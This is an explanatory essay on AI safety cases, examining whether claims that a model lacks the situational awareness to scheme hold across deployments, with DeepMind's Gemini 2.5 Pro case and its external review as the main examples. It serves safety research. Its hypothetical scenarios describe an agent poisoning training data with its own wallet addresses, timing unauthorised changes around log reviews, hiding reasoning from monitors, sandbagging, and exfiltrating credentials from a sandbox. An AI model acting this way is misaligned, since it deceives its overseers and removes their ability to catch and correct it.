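# Limiting claims that an AI model lacks the situational awareness to scheme to particular deployments

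## What is a scheming inability argument, and why does the deployment matter to it?

A safety case lays out a developer's reasoning and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have been adapting it to the most capable AI models. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer can include a scheming inability argument in a safety case, claiming that the model cannot scheme because it lacks something that scheming requires. Often this is situational awareness, roughly the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with its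 ability to use that knowledge and look for more.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the scope covers who can use the model (anyone with a free online account) and how the developer monitors its use (a second AI system flags suspected violations to staff). A reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's case shows otherwise.

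### The model and what surrounds it

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A deployment adds other software around it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the deployer writes and the model reads before the user's input. Retrieval fetches passages from a body of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, and adds them to the model's context, the text available to it when it answers. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to run code or search the web, and that returns its result as text. Memory keeps notes from one session for the model to read in another. The scaffold is the software that connects these parts, assembles the prompts, runs the tools and lets the model act over many steps. The deployment configuration consists of the model version and its system prompts, retrieval sources, tools, memory, permissions and users.

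A bank might deploy a coding assistant whose system prompt states that it works for the payments team, that the bank logs every command the assistant runs, and that a security engineer reads the log each morning. The model had probably already learned from its training data that companies monitor software agents, but it could not have learned there that this bank monitors this assistant, or when. The system prompt supplies both facts, so the model does not have to discover them.

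The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, defines situational awareness as a model's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the context in which it is deployed. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used a similar definition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists three components of that definition: knowledge of facts about language models and deployment settings, the ability to use those facts as a means to an end, and the seeking of new information. The bank's system prompt directly gives the model knowledge but not the skill to exploit it, which the model may or may not have.

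*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a report led by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is the most detailed published treatment of scheming in safety cases. It counts behaviour as scheming only if the system has objectives that differ from those its developers intended, conceals them, and follows a multi-step plan to achieve them. The bank's assistant would be scheming if, to serve an aim of its own, it held back an unauthorised change until the engineer had finished the morning's review, but not if it wrote a faulty payment routine by mistake. Earlier writers had used the word for a strategy that a model adopts during training. Balesni and colleagues deliberately widen it to include scheming that first arises while the model is in use, from what it picks up in its context.

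### Three probabilities

Balesni and colleagues organise the subject with a product of three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Harm" means any outcome, at any time in the system's life, that the safety case declares unacceptable. An inability argument is an argument that P(can scheme) is small.

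A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so if P(can scheme) is 2%, the probability of harm from scheming is at most 2%. This is true even if the model would certainly scheme if it could, and would certainly succeed. The developer therefore does not need to establish what the model's goals are, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But the argument is fragile, because if the true value of P(can scheme) is ten times the estimate, the product is ten times too low, and nothing else in the formula corrects for it. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to separate different lines of argument. They do not ask developers to fill in the numbers, because they expect that any figures produced with current methods would be badly calibrated.

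There are three other lines:

- In a harm inability argument, the developer allows that the model may scheme but argues that it is not capable of causing an unacceptable outcome, even if nobody tries to stop it.
- In a control argument, the developer relies on safeguards such as monitoring and human review, after a red team (people who play the attacker) has tried to get past them.
- In an alignment argument, the developer maintains that the model would not scheme even if it could, a claim that Balesni and colleagues consider too poorly understood to carry a safety case alone.

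*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has the same structure. It uses 29 evaluation tasks to score AI systems on misaligned motives, operational capabilities and weakened control, then multiplies the three scores. It counts situational awareness under weakened control, as one way monitoring can fail, while Balesni and colleagues count it under the ability to scheme. Both choices are defensible, because situational awareness is an ability of the model, but it is awareness of the oversight around the model.

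### Why awareness comes first

The argument that scheming requires situational awareness starts from what a schemer has to work out. Balesni and colleagues call the necessary ability "scheming reasoning" and describe it in two steps. A model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it must first be able to realise that a party with opposing goals has some influence, through oversight, over whether it attains the goal. It must then be able to choose a response and carry it out. It can play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change what the other party wants.

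An assistant that has no notion of a reviewer has no reason to time its actions around the review. It may still do something its developers would hate, but it won't try to hide it, so ordinary checks have a good chance of catching it.

Balesni and colleagues accept two versions of the claim, that a model lacks scheming reasoning altogether or that it lacks it in the deployment at hand. Their example of the second is a model that is not allowed to produce intermediate outputs. If a model can plan only by writing out its reasoning, and the deployment lets it return only a label, it cannot plan. The claim may fail for the same model in a deployment that gives it a private scratchpad.

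The prerequisite concerns only scheming, and a model can do harm without scheming. For example, someone could fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, even if the model couldn't devise that plan itself. Balesni and colleagues therefore list it as a separate assumption that a model incapable of scheming reasoning will not cause the harms in question. They suggest that developers support this assumption with evidence that the training data is secure or that controls would catch the behaviour.

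The other limit is that nobody has shown how much awareness is enough. The external reviewers checked the literature DeepMind had cited for the view that severe harm requires at least "basic" situational awareness. They found that a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but sets no minimum and gives no way to measure one. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues calls awareness a key enabler of deception but also describes alignment failures that need none. Other cited papers measure awareness in language models without identifying the level at which it becomes dangerous. The reviewers conclude that awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, and that the sources support nothing stronger. That seems right, but a weaker prerequisite remains, which is that a schemer needs to know something about who oversees it. How much it needs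 to know presumably depends on how hard that oversight is to get around, which is a fact about the deployment.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers often write safety cases in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false. An argument explains why lower claims or evidence justify a higher claim. Evidence forms the bottom level and includes test results, design documents and operating records.

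For the bank's assistant, the top claim might be that the assistant cannot cause serious harm by scheming while it works for the payments team. This follows deductively from two lower claims, that harm by scheming requires situational awareness and that the assistant does not have enough of it. The evidence for the second claim is a set of tests that the model failed. A further argument has to explain why a model that fails these tests would also lack enough situational awareness at the bank.

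AI safety cases tend to lack that last argument. Feakins and colleagues complain that one published sketch on cyberattacks attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no reasoning in between, and the external reviewers make the same complaint about DeepMind's case. The omission is especially serious in an inability argument, because the evidence consists mostly of things a model did not do, and a model can fail a task for many reasons, such as using tools badly or giving up early.

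A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step of the argument, may fail. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving grounds to think it false, while others undercut the support for it. For example, if a model may have underperformed on purpose, its low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The external reviewers worked through DeepMind's argument node by node and attached defeaters. One defeater that bears directly on situational awareness is that a model's context may supply the information it would need. Those making the case are expected either to answer each defeater, or to record it as a remaining doubt, assess the risk and explain why they accept it.

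### Tests of a model, claims about a deployment

The evidence for inability comes from capability evaluations, which Balesni and colleagues describe as usually having four steps. Evaluators map the capabilities that a harm would require and how they depend on each other, write tasks that measure them, run the model on the tasks, and combine the results into an overall judgement. This procedure assumes that the map is complete, that the tasks cover it, and that the tasks are realistic enough for the results to predict what the system will do in use. It also assumes that elicitation, which uses better prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out a model's best performance, comes close to the model's real ceiling. Balesni and colleagues regard some mismatch with real deployments as an inherent limitation of evaluations, and they expect it to grow as models take on more complex work.

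A safety case is by definition about a particular deployment. Feakins and colleagues cite the classic wording, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats understanding the system and its surroundings as an important part of any safety case. In a nuclear plant, it is fairly clear where the system ends. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional practice relies on well-specified boundaries and stable designs, which generative and agentic AI lacks.

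A deployed system can include much more than the model that was evaluated. DeepMind's safety case did not describe the system it covered, so the external reviewers wrote their own description. It lists eleven components, including the people who assign and review the work, the scaffold, the assembly of prompts and context, memory, access controls, the tool gateway, monitors and logs. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model at the core of this system.

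For some capabilities this might do little harm. If a model cannot design a pathogen in a well-run test, a new system prompt is unlikely to give it that ability. Situational awareness is different because part of it is knowing facts about the situation. The external reviewers distinguish the general knowledge a model may have from training, about AI systems and how organisations test them, from the more specific and useful knowledge it gains in use, through system prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory and repeated interaction. An evaluation of the bare model can measure the general knowledge but miss most of the specific knowledge. Suppose the bank's assistant failed every task in which it had to discover whether anyone was monitoring it. The result would be valid for those tasks, but at the bank the assistant doesn't have to discover this, because the answer is in its system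 prompt.

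## How do published safety cases tie the claim to a deployment?

A developer who wants to argue that a model m cannot scheme, because it lacks the situational awareness, can make either of two claims:

- The unrestricted claim: model m lacks the awareness in every configuration it could run in.
- The scoped claim: model m lacks the awareness in every configuration in the set C.

C is a set of deployment configurations that the developer describes. It might contain every configuration in which the model sorts invoices, has no tools, and returns only the name of a category.

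Let D be the set of all configurations the model could run in, and let A(m, d) mean that model m has enough awareness to scheme when it runs in configuration d. Then:

Unrestricted: for every d in D, not A(m, d)

Scoped: for every d in C, not A(m, d), where C is a subset of D

The unrestricted claim implies the scoped claim, because every configuration in C is also in D. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the invoice model lacks the situational awareness to scheme while it only returns categories, but gains it once someone connects it to the company's chat archive. The unrestricted claim is then false, but the scoped claim is still true, so the scoped claim implies nothing about the model with the archive.

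The scoped claim is therefore easier to support, but a developer who relies on it needs an extra premise:

1. For every d in C, not A(m, d).
2. The configuration that is actually running is in C.
3. Therefore the model, as it is actually running, lacks the awareness to scheme.

The second premise must be checkable, which requires a list of scope conditions, the features of the deployment that must hold for the claim to apply. An engineer can check a condition such as "the model has no tools", but can't check "the model is for internal use" until the developer explains what counts as internal.

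How many configurations to include in C is a matter of judgement. If C contains only one, the developer can test exactly that configuration, but a new line in the system prompt may put the running system outside the claim. A larger C covers more changes but makes the claim harder to defend, because a single configuration in which the model is aware enough to scheme refutes it.

### From "any realistic setting" to a target setting

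*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an inability argument that covers the same range of settings as the unrestricted claim, though it concerns catastrophe in general rather than situational awareness. The argument is that AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. A red team works out what the systems or their users could attempt without restrictions, for instance if the developer had published the model. It then designs proxy tasks that a system would need to be able to do to carry out those attempts. The systems must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them.

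Scaffolding is the weak point. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, so the team has to argue that it came close enough. Any unrestricted claim has this problem, since D includes configurations nobody has built yet. The problem is worse for situational awareness, because D also includes every configuration whose documents describe the oversight in detail.

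Clymer and colleagues say a developer should first describe the deployment. The developer defines the "macrosystem", meaning the models together with the other software and the people needed to run them safely, and then describes the setting it will operate in, including its users and the online services it can reach.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills. Their case is a template, so it does not specify a deployment, but they write that an actual case should state, among other things, whether the release is staged or global and whether users reach the model through the developer's interface or can download it. They ask for more foresight if users can download the model, because a developer cannot effectively withdraw copies people already have. Once anyone can download a model and put it in any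 scaffold, the developer also cannot keep it inside C, so only the unrestricted claim is of much use.

Balesni and colleagues explicitly allow a developer to argue that a model lacks scheming reasoning "in the target deployment setting", for example because the model is not allowed to produce intermediate outputs there. They treat the ability to cause harm in the same way. A model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if it were deployed as a classifier without a scratchpad.

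They also distinguish three kinds of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could detect it:

- Visible reasoning appears in the model's outputs, where a person or another AI system can easily spot it.
- Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the outputs, but in a form that a monitor could miss, such as ordinary words with a private meaning.
- Hidden reasoning needs no intermediate outputs that are visible in the current deployment. It may happen inside the network, or in a scratchpad that nobody monitors.

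Whether reasoning counts as hidden depends on the deployment. If a deployer stops monitoring a scratchpad, visible reasoning becomes hidden even though the model has not changed. A test result for "hidden scheming reasoning" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the overseers could see.

A scope condition that relies on the model lacking something, such as internet access, is sound only if something enforces it against the model. Balesni and colleagues warn in a footnote that a highly autonomous system could gain new means of action without its deployer intending it. The second premise would then fail because of the model's own actions. This is now a practical concern, because in 2026 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrett and colleagues cite the incident as a display of stealth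 and situational awareness.

### An agent that builds training data

The worked example in Balesni and colleagues shows how a developer might try and fail to make a scheming inability argument for one deployment. An AI company plans to use an agent internally to build datasets, which it will use to fine-tune other models for outside partners. One partner wants a model that turns invoices into spreadsheets.

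The agent can complete tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It prompts other language models to generate examples, then filters and plots them, checks their quality and improves the dataset over several rounds. It can run any code inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and can use the company's code repositories and internal chat. It has no direct, unrestricted internet access, and only a limited number of employees may use it. Balesni and colleagues call this a high-stakes setting because the agent works alone for long stretches and directly affects future AI systems.

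The threat in this safety case is that the agent poisons the data. It could use software already in its sandbox to create a wallet for the cryptocurrency Ethereum without going online, then replace a small share of the wallet addresses in the training examples with its own. A model trained on those examples might later send a partner's payments to that wallet. The agent expects the wallet's credentials to stay in its action logs, where a future instance of it could find them. Much of this plan depends on facts about the deployment: the company keeps the logs, later instances may be able to read them, and a partner will use the trained model on real invoices.

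To argue that the agent cannot scheme, the developer tests the underlying model for visible, obfuscated and hidden scheming reasoning. The developer fine-tunes the model on a random half of the tests and scores it on the other half, so that poor elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is less likely to lower the score. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with invented results, in which the model does well on most tests of visible reasoning and shows a basic ability at obfuscated reasoning. They give no results for hidden reasoning.

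They conclude that the developer cannot make the argument because the model is capable of scheming reasoning and people will not always observe what the agent is thinking as it works, so it could scheme unnoticed.

The second ground fits oddly with an inability argument. As Balesni and colleagues define it, such an argument has to hold even if no human tries to prevent the harm. A model that can reason its way to a scheme can do so whether or not anyone reads its reasoning, and observation only changes the chance of catching it. Balesni and colleagues seem to have in mind a weaker version, in which visible reasoning is tolerable as long as somebody is watching. That version may be reasonable, but it depends on oversight, so the scope conditions have to include oversight.

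The claim might hold for a narrower deployment in which the model only marked finished examples as good or bad. But the model could not then build the datasets, which was the purpose of deploying it.

Balesni and colleagues tie the harm inability argument more closely to the deployment than the scheming inability argument. To test for harm inability, the developer simulates the deployment and instructs the agent to carry out the wallet attack, and the agent succeeds about half the time. For scheming inability, the developer tests only the underlying model. This omission doesn't change the conclusion in their example, because the model passes the tests even without access to the company's code and chat, which could only help it.

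### DeepMind's claim about "deployment Y"

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns a real model, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines that case in detail. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

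Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined the case's scope and purpose, built a model of the system, and worked out how it could cause severe harm. They asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion. The review is therefore demanding, and some of what the reviewers found missing may exist in documents that DeepMind did not publish.

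The top claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned. DeepMind supports it with two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
  - It would need the stealth because humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI agents will face oversight at least as strong.
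  - It would need the awareness according to what DeepMind describes as expert consensus.
- Model X does not have both.
  - It lacks the stealth, because it does worse than humans on five proxy tasks.
  - It lacks the awareness, because it does poorly on eleven other proxy tasks.

With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is:

If H, then S and A.

Not both S and A.

Therefore not H.

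This argument is valid, and DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks situational awareness or that it lacks stealth. The reviewers object to this either-or structure, which the guidance for the notation discourages, and recommend that DeepMind argue for both inabilities. Their objection is really to the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities, because if that were true, showing that one was missing would be enough. They doubt the premise partly because a deployment can supply information that the model would otherwise have to work out.

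The top claim in this tree is limited to deployment Y. Y also matters to the stealth requirement, because how much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching. But the awareness claim beneath the top claim is only that model X lacks sufficient situational awareness, with no deployment named, and the evidence comes from a small number of test environments. DeepMind could close this gap by defending the awareness claim for every configuration, or by adding Y to it and arguing that the tests are a good guide to Y. It does neither, and the reviewers rate the test results as only weak support for a claim about deployment.

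The reviewers found other mismatches between the top claim and the text around it. DeepMind's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable", but the top claim has no such qualifier. The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, while the top claim covers severe harm by any route. The reviewers understood this breadth to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm for the case, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

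Barrett and colleagues argued that DeepMind's inability case was a control case because it relied on oversight. That seems right for the stealth branch. If the model needs exceptional stealth only because capable people are checking its work, those people are part of the argument. But Barrett and colleagues could find no operational description of the oversight. DeepMind did not set out who reviews the model's work, who can approve or block an action, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the model down.

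### What "internal deployment" leaves open

DeepMind's text narrows Y to "internal deployment". The external reviewers tried to establish what that meant and could not. They list several things that a reader would need to know:

- Which teams would use the model, and for what work. DeepMind discusses threats to AI research and safety work, from which the reviewers inferred that its own employees might use the model.
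- Which tools and systems the model could reach, such as the internet, internal services or code repositories.
- How much the model could do without a person's approval.
- How many instances would run. The reviewers warn that many instances, each with limited access, could together have something close to administrator rights over the whole network.
- Whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android, Chrome and Google Cloud.

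They could not tell whether "AI model X" meant the bare model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole system including the people who oversee it.

Each of these gaps changes the set C. The reviewers describe several settings in which a Google employee might run such a model, including a sandbox for testing its capabilities, a coding assistant with access to repositories and release tools, and a security tool that searches for vulnerabilities across Chrome, Android and Workspace and so needs to read a lot of code. All three are internal deployments in the ordinary sense. A model in the sandbox might see little beyond its task, while the security tool could come across the code of systems that log and restrict it. A claim about every internal deployment has to hold for the security tool as well, and evidence from a sandbox is a poor guide to whether it does.

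If "internal" meant only DeepMind, C would be smaller, but its boundary would still be unclear. The reviewers point out that the barriers between DeepMind's systems and the rest of Google's may be weaker than those between the company and the internet. If so, a model that only DeepMind's staff use might still reach other parts of Google.

How serious these omissions are depends on what the case was for, which the reviewers also could not determine. Some evidence suggests it was meant to inform a real decision. DeepMind cites the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its public description of the model, and expects the conclusion to hold into the near future. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, DeepMind releases a model externally only after finding the results of its capability assessment acceptable. But in the framework, DeepMind also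 calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and its thresholds in this area illustrative, so the case may instead have been research showing how such an argument could be made.

The placeholders "model X" and "deployment Y" are fine in a research sketch, where whoever uses the argument can fill them in, but they are a serious defect in a deployment decision because nobody can check whether a running system falls under the claim. The reviewers applied the stricter standard, that of a deployment decision. They also praised the case for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned, and for its thoughtful tests, which DeepMind published for others to use. They found it unusually explicit, compared with most public justifications for deploying advanced models, about its structure, its dependence on test results and some of its own weaknesses. They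 attribute the gaps to the state of the field and not to DeepMind in particular. Outsiders could see where the argument loses its connection to the deployment largely because DeepMind set it out step by step.

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either narrow the top claim to state the mechanism of harm and the setting, or add arguments for everything the broader wording covers. They also suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and treating the case as inapplicable wherever those are missing. Anyone assessing the second premise of a scoped argument would then have something definite to check.

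Barrett and colleagues make a more definite claim in a draft safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. The top claim is that the company's own instance of the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They define unacceptable harm in money, deaths and injuries, and identify each configuration by its model version, scaffold and permissions. The draft is unfinished and most of its evidence does not exist yet, but an engineer at the company could tell whether the running agent is the one the claim describes.

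## Does the claim survive when the deployment tells the model about its situation?

A scoped claim covers every configuration the developer describes, and some of those may include prompts or documents about the model's own oversight. The model may still lack situational awareness there, depending on which of the three parts of DeepMind's definition it lacks: knowledge of facts, use of them, or the seeking of new ones. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted DeepMind's argument for their fictional robotics company, treat all three as necessary, so a developer only has to show that one is missing. But they found no evidence that the three parts make up the whole of awareness, and they support requiring the first two with expert judgement that they mark as low confidence. The division is still useful here because a deployment can supply some parts much more easily than others.

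### Which parts a deployment can supply

Knowledge is the easiest part of situational awareness to supply. The bank's system prompt, for example, mentions the daily log review. Employees might also supply knowledge by mistake. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the examples of giving an agent internal security documents or a description of the network, which leaves the agent less to infer. A claim that a model does not know about its oversight therefore depends on how well the deployment controls what people put in the model's context.

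To seek out facts about oversight, an assistant needs the means and the inclination to look. Tools provide the means. If the assistant can search the bank's wiki, one query about code review may return the review schedule. An instruction to read all the project's documentation before changing anything can provide the inclination. An agent can also find facts about oversight by accident, for example when it searches the code for the cause of a failed test and opens the file that configures the monitor.

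A model only needs to seek facts that it does not already have. If awareness strictly required all three parts, a model that never looked for anything would count as unaware even if its system prompt described every monitor and reviewer. It is more accurate to treat seeking as one of three ways to get a fact. A model is then aware enough to scheme if:

1. for each fact the scheme needs, the model learned it in training, receives it from the deployment or can find it; and
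2. the model can use these facts.

A developer can deny the first condition by naming a necessary fact that the model did not learn, does not receive and cannot find. There may be no such fact in a deployment with detailed documents and good search tools, in which case the developer has to deny the second condition.

Using information about the deployment still depends mostly on the model. The system prompt may tell the assistant that an engineer checks the log each morning, but the assistant still has to realize on its own that a change made just after the check would go unnoticed for almost a day, see how this would help it, and act at the right time.

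But a document can state what follows from a fact as well as the fact itself. A guide for new staff might mention that nobody looks at changes made after nine o'clock until the next day. This matters for a test that Balesni and colleagues propose, in which evaluators count how many steps of reasoning a model can reliably chain together without writing anything down. Naming the home country of a song's composer takes two steps, because the model first has to identify the composer. Balesni and colleagues think a model that can manage only one step is unlikely to be able to scheme without written reasoning. But the model doesn't have to work out conclusions that a document already states, so scheming might take only the one step it can manage.

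Agents routinely use facts in their context to reach goals, which also makes the claim harder to defend. If a developer claims that a coding agent cannot use facts about its oversight, they have to explain why it can use facts about the codebase all day but not these. They could easily explain this kind of limit for a small model that sorts invoices, but would struggle to do so for an agent that works alone for hours. The external reviewers also point out that situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, which gives developers a reason to increase it.

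The ability to use facts can also change with the model version. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a red-teaming auditor. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5, the generation that DeepMind's safety case covers. Although these tests measure what models tend to do, they also bear on an inability claim, because a model that reasons this way in a test is clearly able to.

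### The effect on the either-or argument

DeepMind argues that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and that the model does not have both. Suppose the model could use facts about its oversight but lacks them, and the deployment supplies them. The model then has awareness, so the argument holds only if the model lacks stealth.

Some invented figures show how much protection this removes. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness, and treats the two as independent. The chance of both is then 0.5%. If the deployment supplies the awareness, the 10% becomes 100%, and the chance of both rises tenfold to 5%.

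Even the 0.5% was probably too low, because the two estimates are unlikely to be independent. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind supports both claims of inability the same way, by showing that the model fails proxy tasks, and they rate this as a serious weakness. If the model underperformed on purpose, for instance, both estimates would be too low.

The awareness branch fails whether or not the developer counts information in the prompt as part of the model's awareness. A defender of the case might leave it out and argue that the model itself is as ignorant as before. That preserves the claim that the model lacks awareness but undermines the first premise, because if a prompt can stand in for the model's own awareness, severe harm no longer requires the model to have any. At most, "if H, then S" remains of the premise, and the case again depends on stealth alone.

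### The reviewers' objections

The external reviewers' bluntest objection is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness of its own could still cause severe harm, because its context may contain the relevant information. This assumes that the model can use the information. But the reviewers' definition of awareness, which they take from DeepMind, includes that ability, so a model with no awareness at all could not use what it read. The objection does work against a model that could use the information and only lacks it.

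A more careful version of the objection is that the thresholds may be lower than DeepMind assumes. Prompts that leak details of the deployment can supply part of the awareness, and the scaffold can supply part of the stealth. The model then needs less of each than the tests require, so it could fail every test and still be dangerous in use. This objection is better because it allows for degrees of awareness and doesn't require reviewers to claim that the model needs nothing of its own. It also means that the stealth branch may be weaker when the case depends on it most.

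The reviewers also argue that access can substitute for situational awareness. A model may not need to work out how to get around a restriction if someone has given it a privileged account, leaked credentials or overly broad tools. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with a privileged account and open internet access. The agent lists what it can reach, collects credentials, sends some of them outside the sandbox and sets up a lasting foothold there. The reviewers list cybersecurity skill and long-term planning as necessary for this, but situational awareness only as helpful.

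The reviewers cite two accidents against the stealth requirement that are also relevant to awareness. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In both cases, code with no awareness caused harm through its privileged access to important systems.

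None of this shows that a model can scheme without situational awareness, because an agent that does harm by accident is not scheming. The developer can therefore still claim that the model cannot scheme. But to make DeepMind's top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, the developer would also need an argument about access.

The last objection is that the model can learn about its deployment over time. The reviewers describe a route to severe harm that begins with ordinary work. Over many tasks, the model collects pieces of information from prompts and session memory, none revealing enough to set off a monitor. The bank's assistant might note in one session that a merge went through without comment, and in another that the reviewer was away on Fridays. The model may also store what it learns in logs or memory that later instances can read. The claim therefore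 has to hold for anything the memory might later contain, even if it starts empty.

### The remedies

If DeepMind argued for both inabilities, as the external reviewers recommend, the argument would become:

If H, then S or A.

Neither S nor A.

Therefore not H.

This first premise is easier to defend than DeepMind's, because it allows for harm by a stealthy model that learns everything from its prompt, and for harm by an aware model that hides nothing. The second premise is harder to establish, and it is false when the deployment supplies awareness to a model that can use it. The case therefore still fails in such a deployment, even with the remedy. But the remedy does prevent the developer from relying on stealth alone without saying so, which seems better than leaving a case that still looks complete. It does not address the access objection, in which a model does harm with neither ability.

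The reviewers also suggest that DeepMind justify its thresholds again, using an explicit description of the system and realistic routes to harm. At the bank, the developer could start with the unauthorised change. To get it past the engineer, the assistant would have to know that someone reads the log, know when they read it, realise that it could act unseen between readings, and do so. The system prompt supplies the first two, so the threshold should cover only the last two. A test in which the model must also discover the first two sets the threshold too high, and if the model fails it, nobody can tell which of the four it was missing.

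Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels in a way that fits this remedy. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow them. If the deployment supplies something the model would otherwise have to provide, that set gets smaller. The framework also has a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, and Google aims to test models with suitable scaffolding to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. Such testing helps, but even a scaffold with good tools may lack the information about reviewers that a model could find in a particular team's documents.

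The third remedy is to narrow the claim, for example to deployments that tell the model little about its situation. This works only if the narrower claim still covers enough to be useful.

### Replies on behalf of the claim

A developer can reply that having a fact in context doesn't mean the model can plan with it. Some of the tests that Balesni and colleagues describe measure planning separately by giving the model the facts. In one, the model has to protect a server that runs a real application and a decoy for catching attackers, each on its own port. The evaluators tell the model that the attackers can read the file with the current port assignments. The model still has to work out that it should swap the ports and start the applications from the edited file.

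Another test is closer to scheming. The evaluators give the model a goal and strongly encourage it to put that goal first. The model then sees evidence that its developers want something else, and that they will not deploy it if it disobeys them during training. In one run it also sees clear evidence that it is in training, and in another that it is in deployment. It passes only if it consistently follows the developers' goal in training and its own in deployment. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model might count as incapable of scheming if it cannot consistently pass more than half of such tests.

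A model's failure to use facts it was given about its situation is much better evidence for a scoped claim than a failure to find a hidden monitor. A more informative system prompt would probably not have helped, unless it also spelled out what to do. But this argument applies only to models that fail. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that the leading systems were on the verge of reasoning from such facts, and models have become far more capable since. The argument is therefore more useful for small models, or for models that have to answer without written reasoning, than for the most capable agents.

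The second reply is that the claim can still hold in a sparse context, where the model receives little besides its task. The invoice sorter, for example, sees one invoice at a time and keeps nothing from one to the next. Even a model capable of using facts about its oversight would have only the general knowledge it learned in training. It may guess that someone checks a sample of its answers, but it can't find out which ones.

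Keeping a context sparse takes continuous work. Balesni and colleagues recommend keeping the details of control measures secret and preventing instances from accumulating or sharing knowledge about them. They propose these steps to keep safeguards effective over time, but the steps also protect an inability claim. However, the model often needs the same information that reveals oversight to do its work. For example, a coding assistant that cannot read the contribution rules will break them. Limiting the claim to sparse contexts therefore works for classifiers and similar tools but excludes many of the deployments for which companies want agents.

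### Guided use, and success without understanding

Instructions and scaffolds can help the model plan, although the first reply assumes that the deployment supplies only facts. A scaffold might ask the model, before every task, to list whatever could prevent it from finishing and then to propose a way around each item. This is a reasonable way to make an agent more persistent, but it also leads the model from "a reviewer must approve this" to "find a way around the reviewer", even if nobody wrote the two prompts with oversight in mind. A model that would never have made that connection alone only has to answer the prompts.

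If a deployer instructs a model to evade its reviewers, the aim is the deployer's, and the problem is closer to misuse than to scheming. General advice on planning is harder to classify, because the deployer has not asked for evasion and the model might not have thought of evasion without the advice. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, separates whether agents scheme voluntarily from what enables them to scheme successfully when they have guidance. A claim that a model is unable to scheme concerns the second question, so testing the model without guidance does not support the claim for a deployment whose scaffold provides guidance.

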